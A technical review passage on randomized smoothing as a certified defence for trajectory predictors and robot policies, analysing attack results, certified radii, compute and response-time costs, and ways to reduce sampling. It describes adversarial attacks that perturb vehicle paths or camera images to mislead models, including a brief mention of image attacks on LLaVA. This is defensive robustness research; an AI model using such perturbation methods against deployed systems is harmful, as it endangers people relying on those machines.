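Schumann and colleagues tested smoothed trajectory prediction with two prediction models in two traffic situations. In the L-GAP data, from a driving simulator, a vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In the rounD data, recorded at German roundabouts, a vehicle tries to enter in front of a car already on the roundabout. The attacker drives the turning or entering vehicle and makes small changes to its path so that the other car predicts its next movements wrongly.

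The vehicle really follows the altered path and the car observes it correctly, so this differs from an adversarial observation. The attacker uses gradient steps on the vehicle's control inputs to search for the most damaging path. Constraints keep the path drivable and limit the change to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m. The predictions don't control a vehicle in these tests, so an error cannot affect later observations.

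The defence averages 20 predictions, with noise added to either the observed positions or the control inputs. Schumann and colleagues scale the control noise so that the resulting change in position roughly matches σ.

They single out position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT, both with σ = 0.25 m, as settings that reduced the error under every attack. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, first without the 1 m attack and then with it.

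| Model and data | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator | 0.47 → 2.06 | 0.47 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 → 6.34 | 0.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, simulator | 1.17 → 2.95 | 1.16 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

The benefit varies widely. In the simulator, smoothing halves ADAPT's error under attack but reduces Trajectron++'s by only 2%. On the roundabouts, Trajectron++ improves the most under attack, but its error without an attack nearly triples, the largest increase. ADAPT becomes slightly more accurate without an attack, which Schumann and colleagues attribute to smoothing protecting against overfitting.

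An unsuitable noise setting can increase the error under attack. With control noise of σ = 1 m, the error of Trajectron++ on the roundabouts under the 0.25 m attack rose from 4.99 m to 10.60 m. Users should therefore tune the noise on separate data from those used to report the results.

Schumann and colleagues also trained the models on noisy paths from the roundabouts. For Trajectron++ with control noise of σ = 0.25 m, this reduced the error under the 1 m attack from 4.88 m to 1.10 m. The error without an attack fell from 0.53 m to 0.38 m, still about three times that of the unsmoothed model. The same training raised ADAPT's error under attack from 0.57 m to 0.69 m.

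The study doesn't specify whether the attacker averaged over the smoothing noise, but some of its results suggest that the attack worked poorly against smoothed models. With position noise of σ = 1 m, ADAPT's error in the simulator fell from 6.58 m without an attack to 5.72 m under the 1 m attack. An attacker who could evaluate the smoothed model would have done more damage by leaving the path unchanged.

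ADAPT's best result in the table has a similar weakness. Its smoothed error in the simulator was 1.56 m under the 0.5 m attack but 1.43 m under the 1 m attack. Any path allowed under the 0.5 m limit should also be allowed under the 1 m limit, so the 1 m attack missed a more damaging path. Without smoothing, a larger limit never noticeably reduced the error. The table therefore probably overstates the improvements, at least for ADAPT in the simulator.

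*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) had already applied mean and median smoothing to trajectory prediction, with certified bounds, although Schumann and colleagues believe they were the first to use randomized smoothing for this task. The 2024 paper describes how a larger σ tightens the bounds on the prediction but makes the prediction less accurate. With unlimited noise, a predictor returns the same path for every input, which makes it robust but useless. ADAPT with σ = 1 m of position noise is close to this, since its error is large and barely depends on the attack.

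*TrajRS* (2026) instead certifies a yes-or-no property, whether pedestrian predictions lie within a chosen distance of the path the person actually took. One version requires only the best of several predictions to be that close, and another requires all of them to be. The smoothed answer is yes if the property holds with at least 50% probability under the noise. By the same argument as for classifiers, if that probability is 90%, it stays above 50% under any attack of norm below 1.28σ. The check works on recorded data but not while driving, because it needs the pedestrian's future path.

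### How far the attacks exceed the certificates

The manipulation test gives no guarantee for the attacks it used. Like the universal pattern, a change of 16/256 to every value of an 84×84 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.1, or 91 times the noise level of 0.1 on Lift.

At that distance, the bounds for continuous actions guarantee nothing useful. The median could move anywhere between percentiles that are practically 0 and 100, and the formula for the mean allows any action in the output range. The bound keeps the median between the 16th and 84th percentiles only if the attack's norm is at most σ, or 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, an attack of that size changes each value by less than a fifth of one brightness level.

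Adding enough noise to fix this would destroy the image. For a policy with discrete actions, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, even if all the copies agree. A radius of 9.1 would therefore need σ ≈ 2.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so a black pixel and a white one would differ by less than half a standard deviation. Averaging 100 pixels of a uniform object would still leave noise of 0.24 in each colour. With only 100 copies, the largest radius falls to 1.5σ and the required σ rises to about 6.

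A higher-resolution camera wouldn't close the gap either. With four times as many pixels, an attack that changes every value by the same amount has twice the norm. A policy could average each group of four neighbouring pixels and therefore tolerate twice as much noise, but the ratio of the attack's norm to the noise would stay the same.

The gap is smaller when the policy receives only a few numbers. In the quadrotor test, the policy received a position and a velocity, and the attack had a norm of 0.6σ. If an attacker shifts ten observed positions of a vehicle by 0.25 m each, the norm is about 0.79 m, or 3.2σ at the lowest noise level that Schumann and colleagues used. A bound on the median would then run from roughly the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. This range is wide, but the bound may still be informative because even the extreme predictions may lie close together.

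The 20 predictions in the test could not establish such a bound. With 95% confidence at each end, the lowest and highest of 20 outputs enclose only the 14th to 86th percentiles, which is enough for an attack of about 1.1σ. Covering an attack of 3.2σ would take almost 4,000 predictions per decision.

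## What averaging costs in response time

A moving machine does not have time to compute thousands of predictions before each decision. Processing even 100 copies of a camera image can take a robot's computer several seconds, while the robot and the objects around it keep moving.

### The timing account

The response time is the delay between an observation and the action based on it. For a smoothed policy it is

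response time = sensing + ⌈N/B⌉ · t + combining + actuation.

Sensing is the time taken to capture and transfer the observation, and actuation is the time the motors take to respond to a command. B is the number of noisy copies the hardware processes at once, t is the time to process one batch, and ⌈N/B⌉ is N/B rounded up.

Suppose sensing takes 20 ms, one evaluation of the policy 10 ms, combining the outputs 1 ms and actuation 10 ms. Without smoothing, the response time is 40 ms. With 30 copies evaluated one after another, it is 331 ms. If the hardware could process all 30 in the same 10 ms, it would be 41 ms. Combining the outputs rarely adds much to the response time. For 100 copies of a chunk of 50 actions with seven components each, taking the medians means sorting 35,000 numbers, which a modern processor does in a few milliseconds.

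The robot can take longer than the response time to react to a sudden event. If the computer finishes each decision before it starts the next, an event that happens just after the camera captures an image does not appear until the next image. The worst-case reaction time therefore includes almost two rounds of evaluation.

For a diffusion policy, t includes a loop of K denoising steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The N noisy copies can run side by side, but the work is still N × K passes through the denoising network, and at least K of them have to run in sequence, however much hardware is available. The Diffusion Policy that Patil and colleagues smoothed executed eight actions before deciding again. At ten commands a second, eight actions last 0.8 seconds. With 100 copies and 100 denoising steps, that leaves 80 microseconds for each of the 10,000 passes if they run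 one at a time, or 8 ms per step if all the copies go through each step together. Implicit BC scored 1,024 candidate actions in each round of its search, so 100 noisy copies required 102,400 scores per round.

Newer policies use fewer steps. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) ran π0.5 with 10 steps and two versions of GR00T, a model for humanoid robots, with 4 steps. With N = 100, that is still 1,000 passes for π0.5 and 400 for each version of GR00T.

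### Measured times for current policies

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) timed 18 open vision-language-action models on a Jetson AGX Thor, an onboard computer for robots. Without optional optimizations, one evaluation took from 77 ms for X-VLA to 6.3 seconds for VLA-0, which writes out its actions as 208 text tokens, one at a time. The time depended mainly on how many sequential iterations a model needed to produce its actions; the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in log time. Faster software and 4-bit weights cut the time from 318 to 44 ms for π0.5 and from 119 to 46 ms for GR00T N1.7.

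Several other papers give times for graphics cards. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 evaluations a second on an RTX 4090, a desktop card, using less than 1 GB of memory. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) cites 27.3 ms for a carefully tuned π0 with two cameras on the same card. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports measurements on that card of 314 ms for π0.5 without compilation and 123 ms with the fastest method of reusing earlier results. *SmolWAM* (2026) reports 188 ms on a T4, a 70-watt server card used as a stand-in for robot hardware.

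The last three columns below multiply these times by the number of copies. The results are illustrative calculations, not measurements, and assume that the copies are evaluated one after another.

| Policy and hardware | One copy | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, tuned, RTX 4090 | 27 ms | 0.27 s | 0.82 s | 2.7 s |
| TurboVLA, RTX 4090 | 31 ms | 0.31 s | 0.94 s | 3.1 s |
| π0.5, optimized, Jetson Thor | 44 ms | 0.44 s | 1.3 s | 4.4 s |
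| GR00T N1.7, optimized, Jetson Thor | 46 ms | 0.46 s | 1.4 s | 4.6 s |
| X-VLA, Jetson Thor | 77 ms | 0.77 s | 2.3 s | 7.7 s |
| SmolWAM, T4 | 188 ms | 1.9 s | 5.6 s | 19 s |
| π0.5, not compiled, RTX 4090 | 314 ms | 3.1 s | 9.4 s | 31 s |
| VLA-0, Jetson Thor | 6.3 s | 63 s | 189 s | 630 s |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Xu and colleagues include the time spent preparing the images on the main processor, whereas *TurboVLA* starts timing once the inputs are on the graphics card. The difference can be large, since preparation takes about 18 ms, or 39%, of the optimized GR00T N1.7 evaluation.

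The simulated arms in LIBERO execute 20 actions a second, one every 50 ms. No policy in the table can evaluate even ten copies in that time. Action chunks allow more time, since the arm can execute one chunk while the computer prepares the next. The optimized π0.5 predicted ten actions at a time, enough for half a second. Ten copies take 0.44 seconds, so the next chunk would arrive just in time. With 30 copies, the arm would run out of actions and wait 0.8 seconds after every half second of movement.

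Xu and colleagues count a model as fast enough if its evaluation time divided by the number of actions in a chunk is below 50 ms, and 10 of their 19 configurations pass. A robot whose model passes can still be slow to respond, because every action in a chunk comes from the same observation. Some of these models predict 50 actions at once, and the last action reaches the motors about two and a half seconds after the first.

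### When copies can run in parallel

Batching can avoid much of the added time, depending on what limits the hardware. To evaluate a network, a graphics processor loads the weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. The two overlap, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. If loading takes longer, the network is memory-bound, and additional copies add almost no time because they use the weights already loaded. Once the arithmetic takes longer, the network is compute-bound, and each further copy adds the full time of its own arithmetic.

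The parts of a single policy can differ in how many copies can run in the time of one. Jiang and colleagues modelled π0, which encodes three camera images, passes about 800 tokens through a language model and then denoises a chunk of 50 actions. The denoising part handles few tokens, so it does only 54 operations per byte loaded. An RTX 4090 can do 164 operations in the time it takes to load a byte, so about three copies of this part can run in the time of one. The image encoder and the language model are already compute-bound with one copy, and they account for 24 ms of the policy's 31 ms running time. On a Jetson Thor, whose memory is much slower relative to its arithmetic, every part is memory-bound. By the same reasoning, about 27 copies of the denoising part could run in the time of one, but fewer than three copies of the language model.

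The next table extends their figures to batches by taking the longer of the loading and arithmetic times for each part. The B100 is a data-centre processor.

| Hardware | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | 53 ms | 0.11 s | 0.29 s | 0.97 s |
| RTX 4090 | 31 ms | 0.26 s | 0.79 s | 2.6 s |
| B100 | 3 ms | 0.025 s | 0.075 s | 0.25 s |

On the Jetson, evaluating 100 copies in a batch is about five times as fast as evaluating them one at a time. On the RTX 4090, batching takes only 16% less time. The Jetson is slower than the RTX 4090 with one copy but faster with ten, because the RTX 4090's main advantage is fast memory, which matters little in a large batch.

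These estimates are optimistic because they assume that software uses the hardware perfectly, while the tuned version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the modelled speed. Jiang and colleagues also put the Jetson's speed at about 400 trillion operations a second, while Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion. With the lower figure, 100 copies would take about 1.5 seconds. The measurements by Xu and colleagues still support the general pattern. On the Jetson, the denoising steps of the optimized models used only a small fraction of the available arithmetic capacity, while the language-model part of π0.5 was near the point where that capacity limits speed.

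Averaging affects image preparation time differently, because preparation runs on the main processor. If the controller adds the noise after preparation, it prepares each image only once, but the certificate then applies to changes in the prepared image, which may be smaller than the camera image. If the controller adds the noise to the camera image, it has to prepare every copy. For GR00T N1.7, preparing 100 copies at 18 ms each would take 1.8 seconds, unless the software prepared several at once.

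Memory capacity is a less common obstacle. Based on figures from Jiang and colleagues, π0 occupies about 5 GB, and the intermediate results that the denoising steps reuse would add roughly 1.3 GB for 100 copies. But a version of the model with 16.7 billion parameters doesn't fit on an RTX 4090 even with one copy.

Power limits a mobile robot more severely. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) compares two onboard computers and a server near the robot, with power budgets of 15 to 450 watts. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) lists the older Jetson AGX Orin's power settings as 15, 30 or 50 watts, or no cap. Each lower setting reduces the available processing resources, so a robot that uses one to save its battery has less computing capacity for extra copies. A B100 would have to be in a server, and the connection adds to the response time. In the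 model of Jiang and colleagues, it adds about 5 ms over WiFi 7, 25 ms over 5G, and 270 ms over 4G to a distant data centre.

None of this is a problem for a small policy that receives a few measurements instead of images. The quadrotor policy that Figueiredo and colleagues smoothed has two hidden layers of 128 units, so each evaluation takes about 18,000 multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, a modest rate for a laptop, 30 copies take about half a millisecond. Figueiredo and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop processor but report no running times, and they warn that repeated evaluation may be prohibitive for large networks. Wu and colleagues timed their smoothed game-playing agents at two to nine seconds for 10,000 copies, or 0.2 to 0.9 ms per copy.

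### Guarantee against time

The number of copies, N, also limits the radius that can be certified. The table gives the largest certifiable radius at α = 0.001 when all N copies agree, and the time they take. One time column uses the optimized π0.5 at 44 ms per copy, and the other uses the batch estimate for π0 on a B100.

| Sample count N | Largest radius | Jetson Thor, one at a time | B100, in batches |
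|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0 | 0.44 s | 0.025 s |
| 30 | 0.8σ | 1.3 s | 0.075 s |
| 100 | 1.5σ | 4.4 s | 0.25 s |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 44 s | 2.5 s |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 73 min | 4 min |

Nine copies or fewer cannot give a certificate at this confidence, because a unanimous vote could still come from a policy that chooses the action less than half the time. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 multiplies the time by a thousand but the certified radius by only two and a half.

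The same limits apply to the median of a continuous action.

The controller doesn't have to do all the computation in the table while it is running. It needs an averaged action at every decision, but an engineer can compute certificates for chosen observations before deployment, taking as long as necessary. A certificate can therefore use 100,000 copies even if the robot later takes the median of only nine. The engineer uses the 100,000 copies to estimate precisely how often a single output is acceptable, then applies the binomial formula for trimmed averages to get the guarantee for the median of nine.

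Certifying 1,000 images with 100,000 copies each would keep one Jetson busy for 51 days, or a B100 for about three. This is practical for a fixed set of test images, but the robot will also see new ones. If it certifies each decision as it acts, its response time includes the time to process all the copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, call the usual tens or hundreds of thousands of copies impractical for vision-language-action models, and look for ways to certify with fewer.

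### Why delay can make a machine unstable

Delay does the most harm when errors grow by themselves, as they do for a pole that has begun to tip over. The simplest model of this is

dx/dt = ax + u,

where x is the deviation from the desired position, u is the command and a is the rate at which an uncorrected deviation grows. With a = 3 per second, it doubles every 0.23 seconds. A uniform rod about 1.6 m long, standing on its end, tips over at roughly this rate.

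A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it observes. If its response time is τ, the command is u(t) = −k·x(t − τ), where k is the gain. Any k greater than a brings the deviation back to zero when there is no delay, but a strong push that is delayed can arrive after the deviation has gone and drive the machine to the other side.

At the gain where this starts to happen, x swings back and forth with constant size and some frequency ω. Putting such a swing into the equation gives a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ), and dividing the second by the first gives

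tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ).

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the left side is always greater than 1, so the equation has a solution there only if aτ is less than 1. The controller then works for gains between a and a/cos(ωτ), but no gain works if aτ is 1 or more.

The table applies this to a = 3 per second and an evaluation time of 10 ms per copy, with copies run in sequence and all other delays ignored.

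| Copies N | Delay τ | aτ | Gains that stabilize the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 s | 0.03 | 3 to 155 |
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.3 | 3 to 13.9 |
| 30 | 0.3 s | 0.9 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 s | 3 | None |

Thirty copies look just about feasible, but the calculation assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. A computer that finishes one decision before starting the next has to hold each command for the whole of the following evaluation. Let xⱼ be the deviation at the start of evaluation j, and let A = e^(aτ) be the factor by which an uncorrected deviation grows during one evaluation. The command in force during evaluation j comes from the observation at the start of evaluation j − 1, so

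xⱼ₊₁ = A·xⱼ − c·xⱼ₋₁,

where c is proportional to the gain. The deviation dies out only if c lies between A − 1 and 1, which is possible only if A is less than 2. In other words, an uncorrected deviation must not double during one evaluation. For a = 3 per second, this limits the delay to 0.23 seconds, or 23 copies at 10 ms each. Thirty copies are too many.

These limits apply to simple proportional control. If the controller also uses the speed of the deviation, a balancing rod can tolerate a continuous delay with aτ up to about 1.4, which still rules out 100 copies. A controller with an accurate model of the machine can tolerate longer delays, because it uses the commands it has already sent to predict where the machine will be when the new command takes effect. But the prediction multiplies any error in the observation, including one introduced by an attacker, by e^(aτ), which is 2.5 for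 30 copies and 20 for 100. Smoothing with 100 copies would have to reduce the effect of an attack about twentyfold just to offset the amplification caused by its delay.

### Moving objects and slow tasks

Delay also matters for a stable machine if its target moves. Suppose an arm picks objects from a conveyor belt that moves at 10 cm a second, and the policy aims where it last saw the object. Each noisy copy gives a position with a random error of 2 cm and takes 10 ms. Averaging N copies reduces the random error to 2/√N cm, but the object moves 0.1·N cm in the meantime.

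The total error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is 2.0 cm for one copy, 1.0 cm for six, 3.0 cm for thirty and 10 cm for a hundred. Six copies give the smallest error of these, but are too few to certify anything at α = 0.001. Thirty copies give a larger error than no averaging.

An arm that knows the belt's speed can aim ahead, so the delay matters only when an object moves unexpectedly. A ball in free flight is fairly predictable, but a person's hand isn't. If a hand moving at 1 m a second changes direction just after the camera captures an image, it can be 30 cm from its expected position 0.3 seconds later. With 30 copies at 10 ms each, a quadrotor flying at 5 m a second travels 1.5 m in those 0.3 seconds before it begins to avoid an obstacle that has just come into view.

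The cart that removes a tenth of its offset at each step tolerates more delay, because its offset stays constant instead of growing when nobody steers it. Suppose an evaluation takes m steps and the cart holds each steering command for that long. It then removes 0.1·m of the offset it observed one evaluation earlier, and by the same kind of calculation it settles as long as 0.1·m is less than 1. At ten steps a second, the evaluation has to take less than one second. Thirty copies at 10 ms each take 0.3 seconds, so the cart settles. A hundred take one second, and the cart swings from side to side without settling. Gentler steering would fix this but would correct the offset more slowly.

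A robot arm that moves a soda can between bins may not need to respond quickly, because the can does not move until the gripper touches it. The arm can stop and compute before each chunk. At 20 actions a second and ten actions per chunk, a 20-second movement requires 40 decisions. With the optimized π0.5 and copies evaluated one at a time, these pauses would lengthen the movement to about 73 seconds for 30 copies and more than three minutes for 100. This may be acceptable in a laboratory, but less so on a production line. Pausing also fails whenever something moves by itself, for example when the can begins to slip from the gripper.

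The published success rates of smoothed policies don't account for this computing time. In the quadrotor simulation, each action takes effect from the state that the policy observed, as if 30 evaluations took no time. Simulators for tasks such as Lift also normally pause until they receive the next action. Diffusion Policy's success rate of 0.98 under attack with 100 copies therefore applies to an arm whose surroundings don't change while the policy computes. A real arm could come close to this by pausing if it is lifting a cube that lies still on a table. Tests of catching, balancing or flying need to keep the simulation running while the policy computes.

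## Ways to reduce the response-time cost

The response time of a smoothed policy depends mainly on how many noisy copies it evaluates and how long each one takes. An engineer can reduce either of these, run the policy less often, or replace the sampling with a calculation on the network's weights. These methods differ widely in how much time they save, and with some of them the guarantee no longer holds in a closed loop.

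### Fewer noisy copies

The sampling error in a vote share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If a share p of all possible noisy copies favours one action, the certifier's lower bound falls on average about z√(p(1 − p)/N) below p, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. Seferis and colleagues translate this into a loss of radius. For a model whose vote shares mostly exceed 0.7, they estimate that the average certified radius is

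1 − 1.64·z/√N

times the radius from unlimited copies. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000, 95% for 10,000 and 98% for 100,000.

The formula was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, by certifying that small changes to an image could not make the model comply with harmful requests. With 100 copies instead of 10,000, the average radius fell by about half, as the formula predicts, and certified accuracy fell by about 15%.

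Seferis and colleagues conclude that two to three orders of magnitude fewer copies suffice with minimal loss. This is fair for two orders, since going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about 16%, but going to 100 shrinks it by more than half.

They also state that the same ratio holds for each individual input, but their own approximation for the lower bound implies that inputs with closer votes lose a larger share of their radius. With 100 copies, an input with a vote share of 95% keeps 71% of its radius, while one with a share of 70% keeps only 24%.

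Seferis and colleagues apply a vote to robots by treating commands as classes. Their example is the Stretch 3, a wheeled service robot with commands such as "base-forward", "gripper-open" and "arm-raise", some of which have slow and fast versions. If the model always outputs one of these commands, the guarantee for classifiers applies directly. If it writes free text that may contain typing errors, a second program, called the oracle, assigns each text to a command.

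The oracle can make mistakes. For two commands and an oracle that confuses them equally often in both directions, with error rate ε, Seferis and colleagues show that the true share of the winning command is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

where q is the share that the oracle reports. If the oracle reports 90% and errs 5% of the time, the true share is 94%. Ignoring the errors is therefore safe in this case. It isn't safe if the errors go only one way. An oracle that reads one "stop" in ten as "forward", but never the reverse, reports 90% for "forward" when the true share is 88.9%. For a robot this hardly matters, because it executes whatever command the oracle returns. An engineer can certify the model and the oracle together as one classifier, without any assumption about errors.

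Using fewer copies doesn't invalidate a certificate in a closed loop, because the lower bound already accounts for N. But the formula for the average radius assumes that most votes are clear, and an attacked robot may reach states where the votes are closer.

Response time can also fall by a smaller proportion than the number of copies. On four A100 server cards, LLaVA 1.6 took about 1.6 seconds for any number of copies up to about 50, so cutting N from 50 to 10 would have saved no time. It took 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000.

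### Stopping once the answer is clear

A controller can also decide during sampling how many copies it needs. Suppose it has picked an action from a few separate copies and must check whether an attack of norm 0.5σ could change that action. The attack cannot change it if the action's true vote share exceeds Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

The controller can plan three checks, after 25, 50 and 100 copies, and allow each a third of the accepted error α = 0.001. It can't simply check after every copy and stop at the first favourable result, because each check is another chance to be wrong. With the error divided this way, the first check succeeds only if all 25 copies agree, and the second succeeds if at most four of the 50 disagree. If the true share of agreeing copies is 98%, the controller stops after 25 copies in 60% of cases and almost always by 50, so it needs 35 copies on average instead of 100.

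For a moving machine, the longest delay matters more than the average. If the true share is 75%, the controller will usually evaluate all 100 copies and still have no certificate. An attacker who pushes the vote towards a tie can therefore slow the machine's response without changing its action. A fixed time limit prevents this, but the controller must then act without a certificate when time runs out.

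*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured two methods that adapt the number of copies to the input. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, they used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average instead of 10,000. The savings are modest because both methods were set to estimate the radius closely. A controller that only has to check whether the radius exceeds the attack budget can stop much earlier.

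### Predicting the vote with a second network

Park and colleagues go further and remove the sampling from deployment altogether. RRISE trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from a single image without added noise:

1. For each training image, evaluate the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies and record each class's share of the votes.
2. Start the surrogate as a copy of the base classifier and retrain its last part to output these shares.
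3. On a separate set of images, measure how far the surrogate overestimates the share of its preferred class.
4. Choose a correction δ large enough to cover most of these overestimates.
5. In deployment, run the surrogate once, subtract δ from its highest predicted share and convert the result into a radius.

If the surrogate predicts 0.90 and δ is 0.05, the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.25·Φ⁻¹(0.85) ≈ 0.26.

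The surrogate's certified accuracy on four image collections was within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy obtained with 10,000 copies. It was 70.3% instead of 70.9% on CIFAR-10, and 33.9% instead of 34.8% on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. An earlier surrogate with a different training loss reached only 17.8% on CIFAR-100. These figures count every correct answer with a radius above zero, so they provide little evidence about whether the larger radii are right.

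In this comparison, Park and colleagues set the accepted failure probability at 25% for both the surrogate and sampling, which allows many errors. With 10,000 copies, a certifier could lower this to 0.1% with little reduction in radius. For the surrogate, a lower failure probability requires a larger δ, because δ has to cover its worst predictions. The 25% is also a share of all inputs, so if the surrogate certifies only half of them, up to half of its certificates could be false without violating the guarantee.

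Preparing RRISE's training data takes a lot of computation, so RRISE saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries compared with full sampling, and after about 200,000 compared with the adaptive methods. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches 200,000 queries in under six hours, so this is a small obstacle.

The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring or recalibration if the source changes, but an attacker changes it deliberately, which is the obstacle to applying the guarantee in control.

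For example, suppose the smoothed policy steers left for the true observation and for every change with a norm below 0.26. An attacker finds a change of norm 0.2 for which the surrogate predicts a 97% share for "right". The smoothed policy would still steer left, but the controller runs only the surrogate, so it steers right and reports a large certified radius. The surrogate receives one observation without added noise, so it can have the same weaknesses as any unsmoothed network.

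Even without an attack, the robot's actions affect which observations it receives. If the surrogate's choices lead the robot to states that the calibration set doesn't cover, δ may be too small there. An engineer could calibrate on whole episodes, as Lu and colleagues do for CertVLA, but this would not cover attacked observations.

A surrogate could still help before deployment by screening millions of recorded, unattacked observations for states where the vote is close. The engineer could then certify those states by sampling. The deployed controller would have to run the real smoothed policy.

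### Making each copy cheaper

Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser runs each noisy copy through two networks, and the denoiser is often the larger one. A representation-consistency model replaces both with a single network. During pre-training, this network learns to give an image nearly the same internal representation at different noise levels. A final layer is then added, and the whole network is fine-tuned on labelled images. A 2025 paper reported that this method used 85 times less compute at inference, on average, than diffusion-based smoothing.

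Unlike RRISE, this approach keeps the sampling. The classifier receives fresh noise on every copy, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues still applies. It would also apply to a policy built the same way, even in states the training data never covered, although the policy might act badly there.

Replacing the denoiser saves time only because the original is slow, and a policy trained directly on noisy observations has no denoiser to replace. A faster denoiser also doesn't speed up the rest of the policy. If a denoiser takes 200 ms and the robot policy behind it takes 44 ms, removing the denoiser entirely makes processing each noisy copy of the observation 5.5 times as fast, not 85 times. Processing a hundred copies one after another would still take 4.4 seconds.

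### One noisy copy per step

The smoothed policy of Kumar and colleagues evaluates only one noisy copy of the observation at each step, so it avoids live averaging and responds as fast as the unsmoothed policy.

Acting on a single noisy copy makes the actions noisier, and the guarantee covers only the total reward, not any single command. In the lane example, each steering command had a random error of 3° when the controller used one copy, compared with 1° when it averaged nine. The difference is larger for the worst commands. If an attack leaves 90% of the noisy outputs acceptable, a controller that executes a single output each time has only a 12% chance of issuing 20 commands without an unacceptable one, compared with 98% if it executes the median of nine.

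The machine's inertia can do some of the averaging. Suppose one evaluation takes 10 ms and the controller sends a command every 100 ms, averaged over ten noisy copies of one observation. It could instead send a noisy command every 10 ms, each computed from a new observation. A heavy cart responds to roughly the average of ten such commands, so its path is about as smooth, and the controller always uses the latest observation. This works only if the camera is fast enough and the motors tolerate the jitter.

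Both options give the same reward guarantee. If the attacker can change each observation by a fixed amount, ten times as many observations raise the total ℓ2 budget by a factor of √10. Averaging ten copies of each observation has the same effect, by the composition rule.

### Executing longer action chunks

A policy that outputs an action chunk can run less often, which leaves more time for each decision.

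Longer chunks may also make an attack less effective. In the first version of their study, Kalra and colleagues tested this with Diffusion Policy on the Lift task. The policy always predicted 16 actions, but the researchers varied how many the robot executed. Under a fixed universal attack pattern, the success rate rose with the number executed. They suggest this is because the robot receives fewer attacked observations, so errors have less chance to build up.

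The reward guarantee supports this explanation if the attacker has a fixed limit per observation. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.1σ, the guaranteed probability fell to 0.065 over 1,000 steps. If the agent executes ten actions per observation, it receives only 100 observations, and the guarantee rises to 0.74, assuming the agent still reaches its target score in 95% of unattacked episodes. The guarantee doesn't rise if the attacker has a fixed budget for the whole episode, because the attacker can concentrate it on fewer observations.

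With longer chunks, each attacked observation can also do more damage. In the lane example, a single command of −30° instead of 2° moves the cart 64 cm to the side. Ten such commands from one attacked observation would move it 6.4 m before the policy could correct it. The test on Lift used the same pattern for every frame and no smoothing, so it doesn't show how longer chunks perform against an attacker who chooses when to attack.

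Kalra and colleagues expect very long chunks to lower performance, because the robot reacts late and recovers poorly from its own mistakes. The Lift task hardly tests this, since the cube lies still until the gripper touches it.

### Computing while the robot moves

With a simple controller, the robot stops at the end of each chunk and waits for the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) removes this pause with asynchronous execution, where the policy computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

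However, the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. Suppose a robot arm is passing above an obstacle when the new chunk, computed from an observation seven steps old, goes below it. Switching to the new chunk would require a violent movement. Averaging the two chunks would send the arm towards the obstacle, which is the same failure as averaging over action modes.

Their method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Let d be the time to compute a chunk divided by the control period, rounded down. The controller proceeds as follows:

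1. It starts computing a new chunk while the robot executes the current one, and estimates d from recent delays.
2. It fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those of the current one, because the robot will have executed them before the new chunk is ready.
3. During denoising, it pulls the later actions that overlap with the current chunk towards their old values, with less force the further ahead they are.
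4. It leaves the actions beyond the end of the current chunk free.

For instance, with 16 actions per chunk and a delay of four steps, it might fix the first four actions. The pull then falls from 0.71 to 0.01 across the next seven, where 1 means fixed, and the last five are free. The policy needs no retraining, but it must generate its actions by diffusion or the related flow matching.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a match. The method still worked with delays of more than 300 ms, and the robot made the same movements 20% faster than when it paused between chunks.

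Later work refines how the chunks join. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that jumps between chunks occur even with pauses and asynchronous execution makes them worse. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) uses policies that represent actions as discrete tokens. In *CT-VAM* (2026), the overlapping actions follow the same path from noise to data as in training, instead of only ending at the right values. Its analysis also shows that the robot waits only for the first chunk if each later one is ready in time.

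These methods could leave time for smoothing, though none of the tests included it. Real-time chunking requires d to be at most half the chunk length. If a policy takes 44 ms per copy and the robot executes 20 actions a second, a chunk of ten actions leaves time for six copies evaluated one after another, and a chunk of 50 leaves time for 29. Both figures are slightly too high, because the pull towards the old chunk adds computation to every denoising step.

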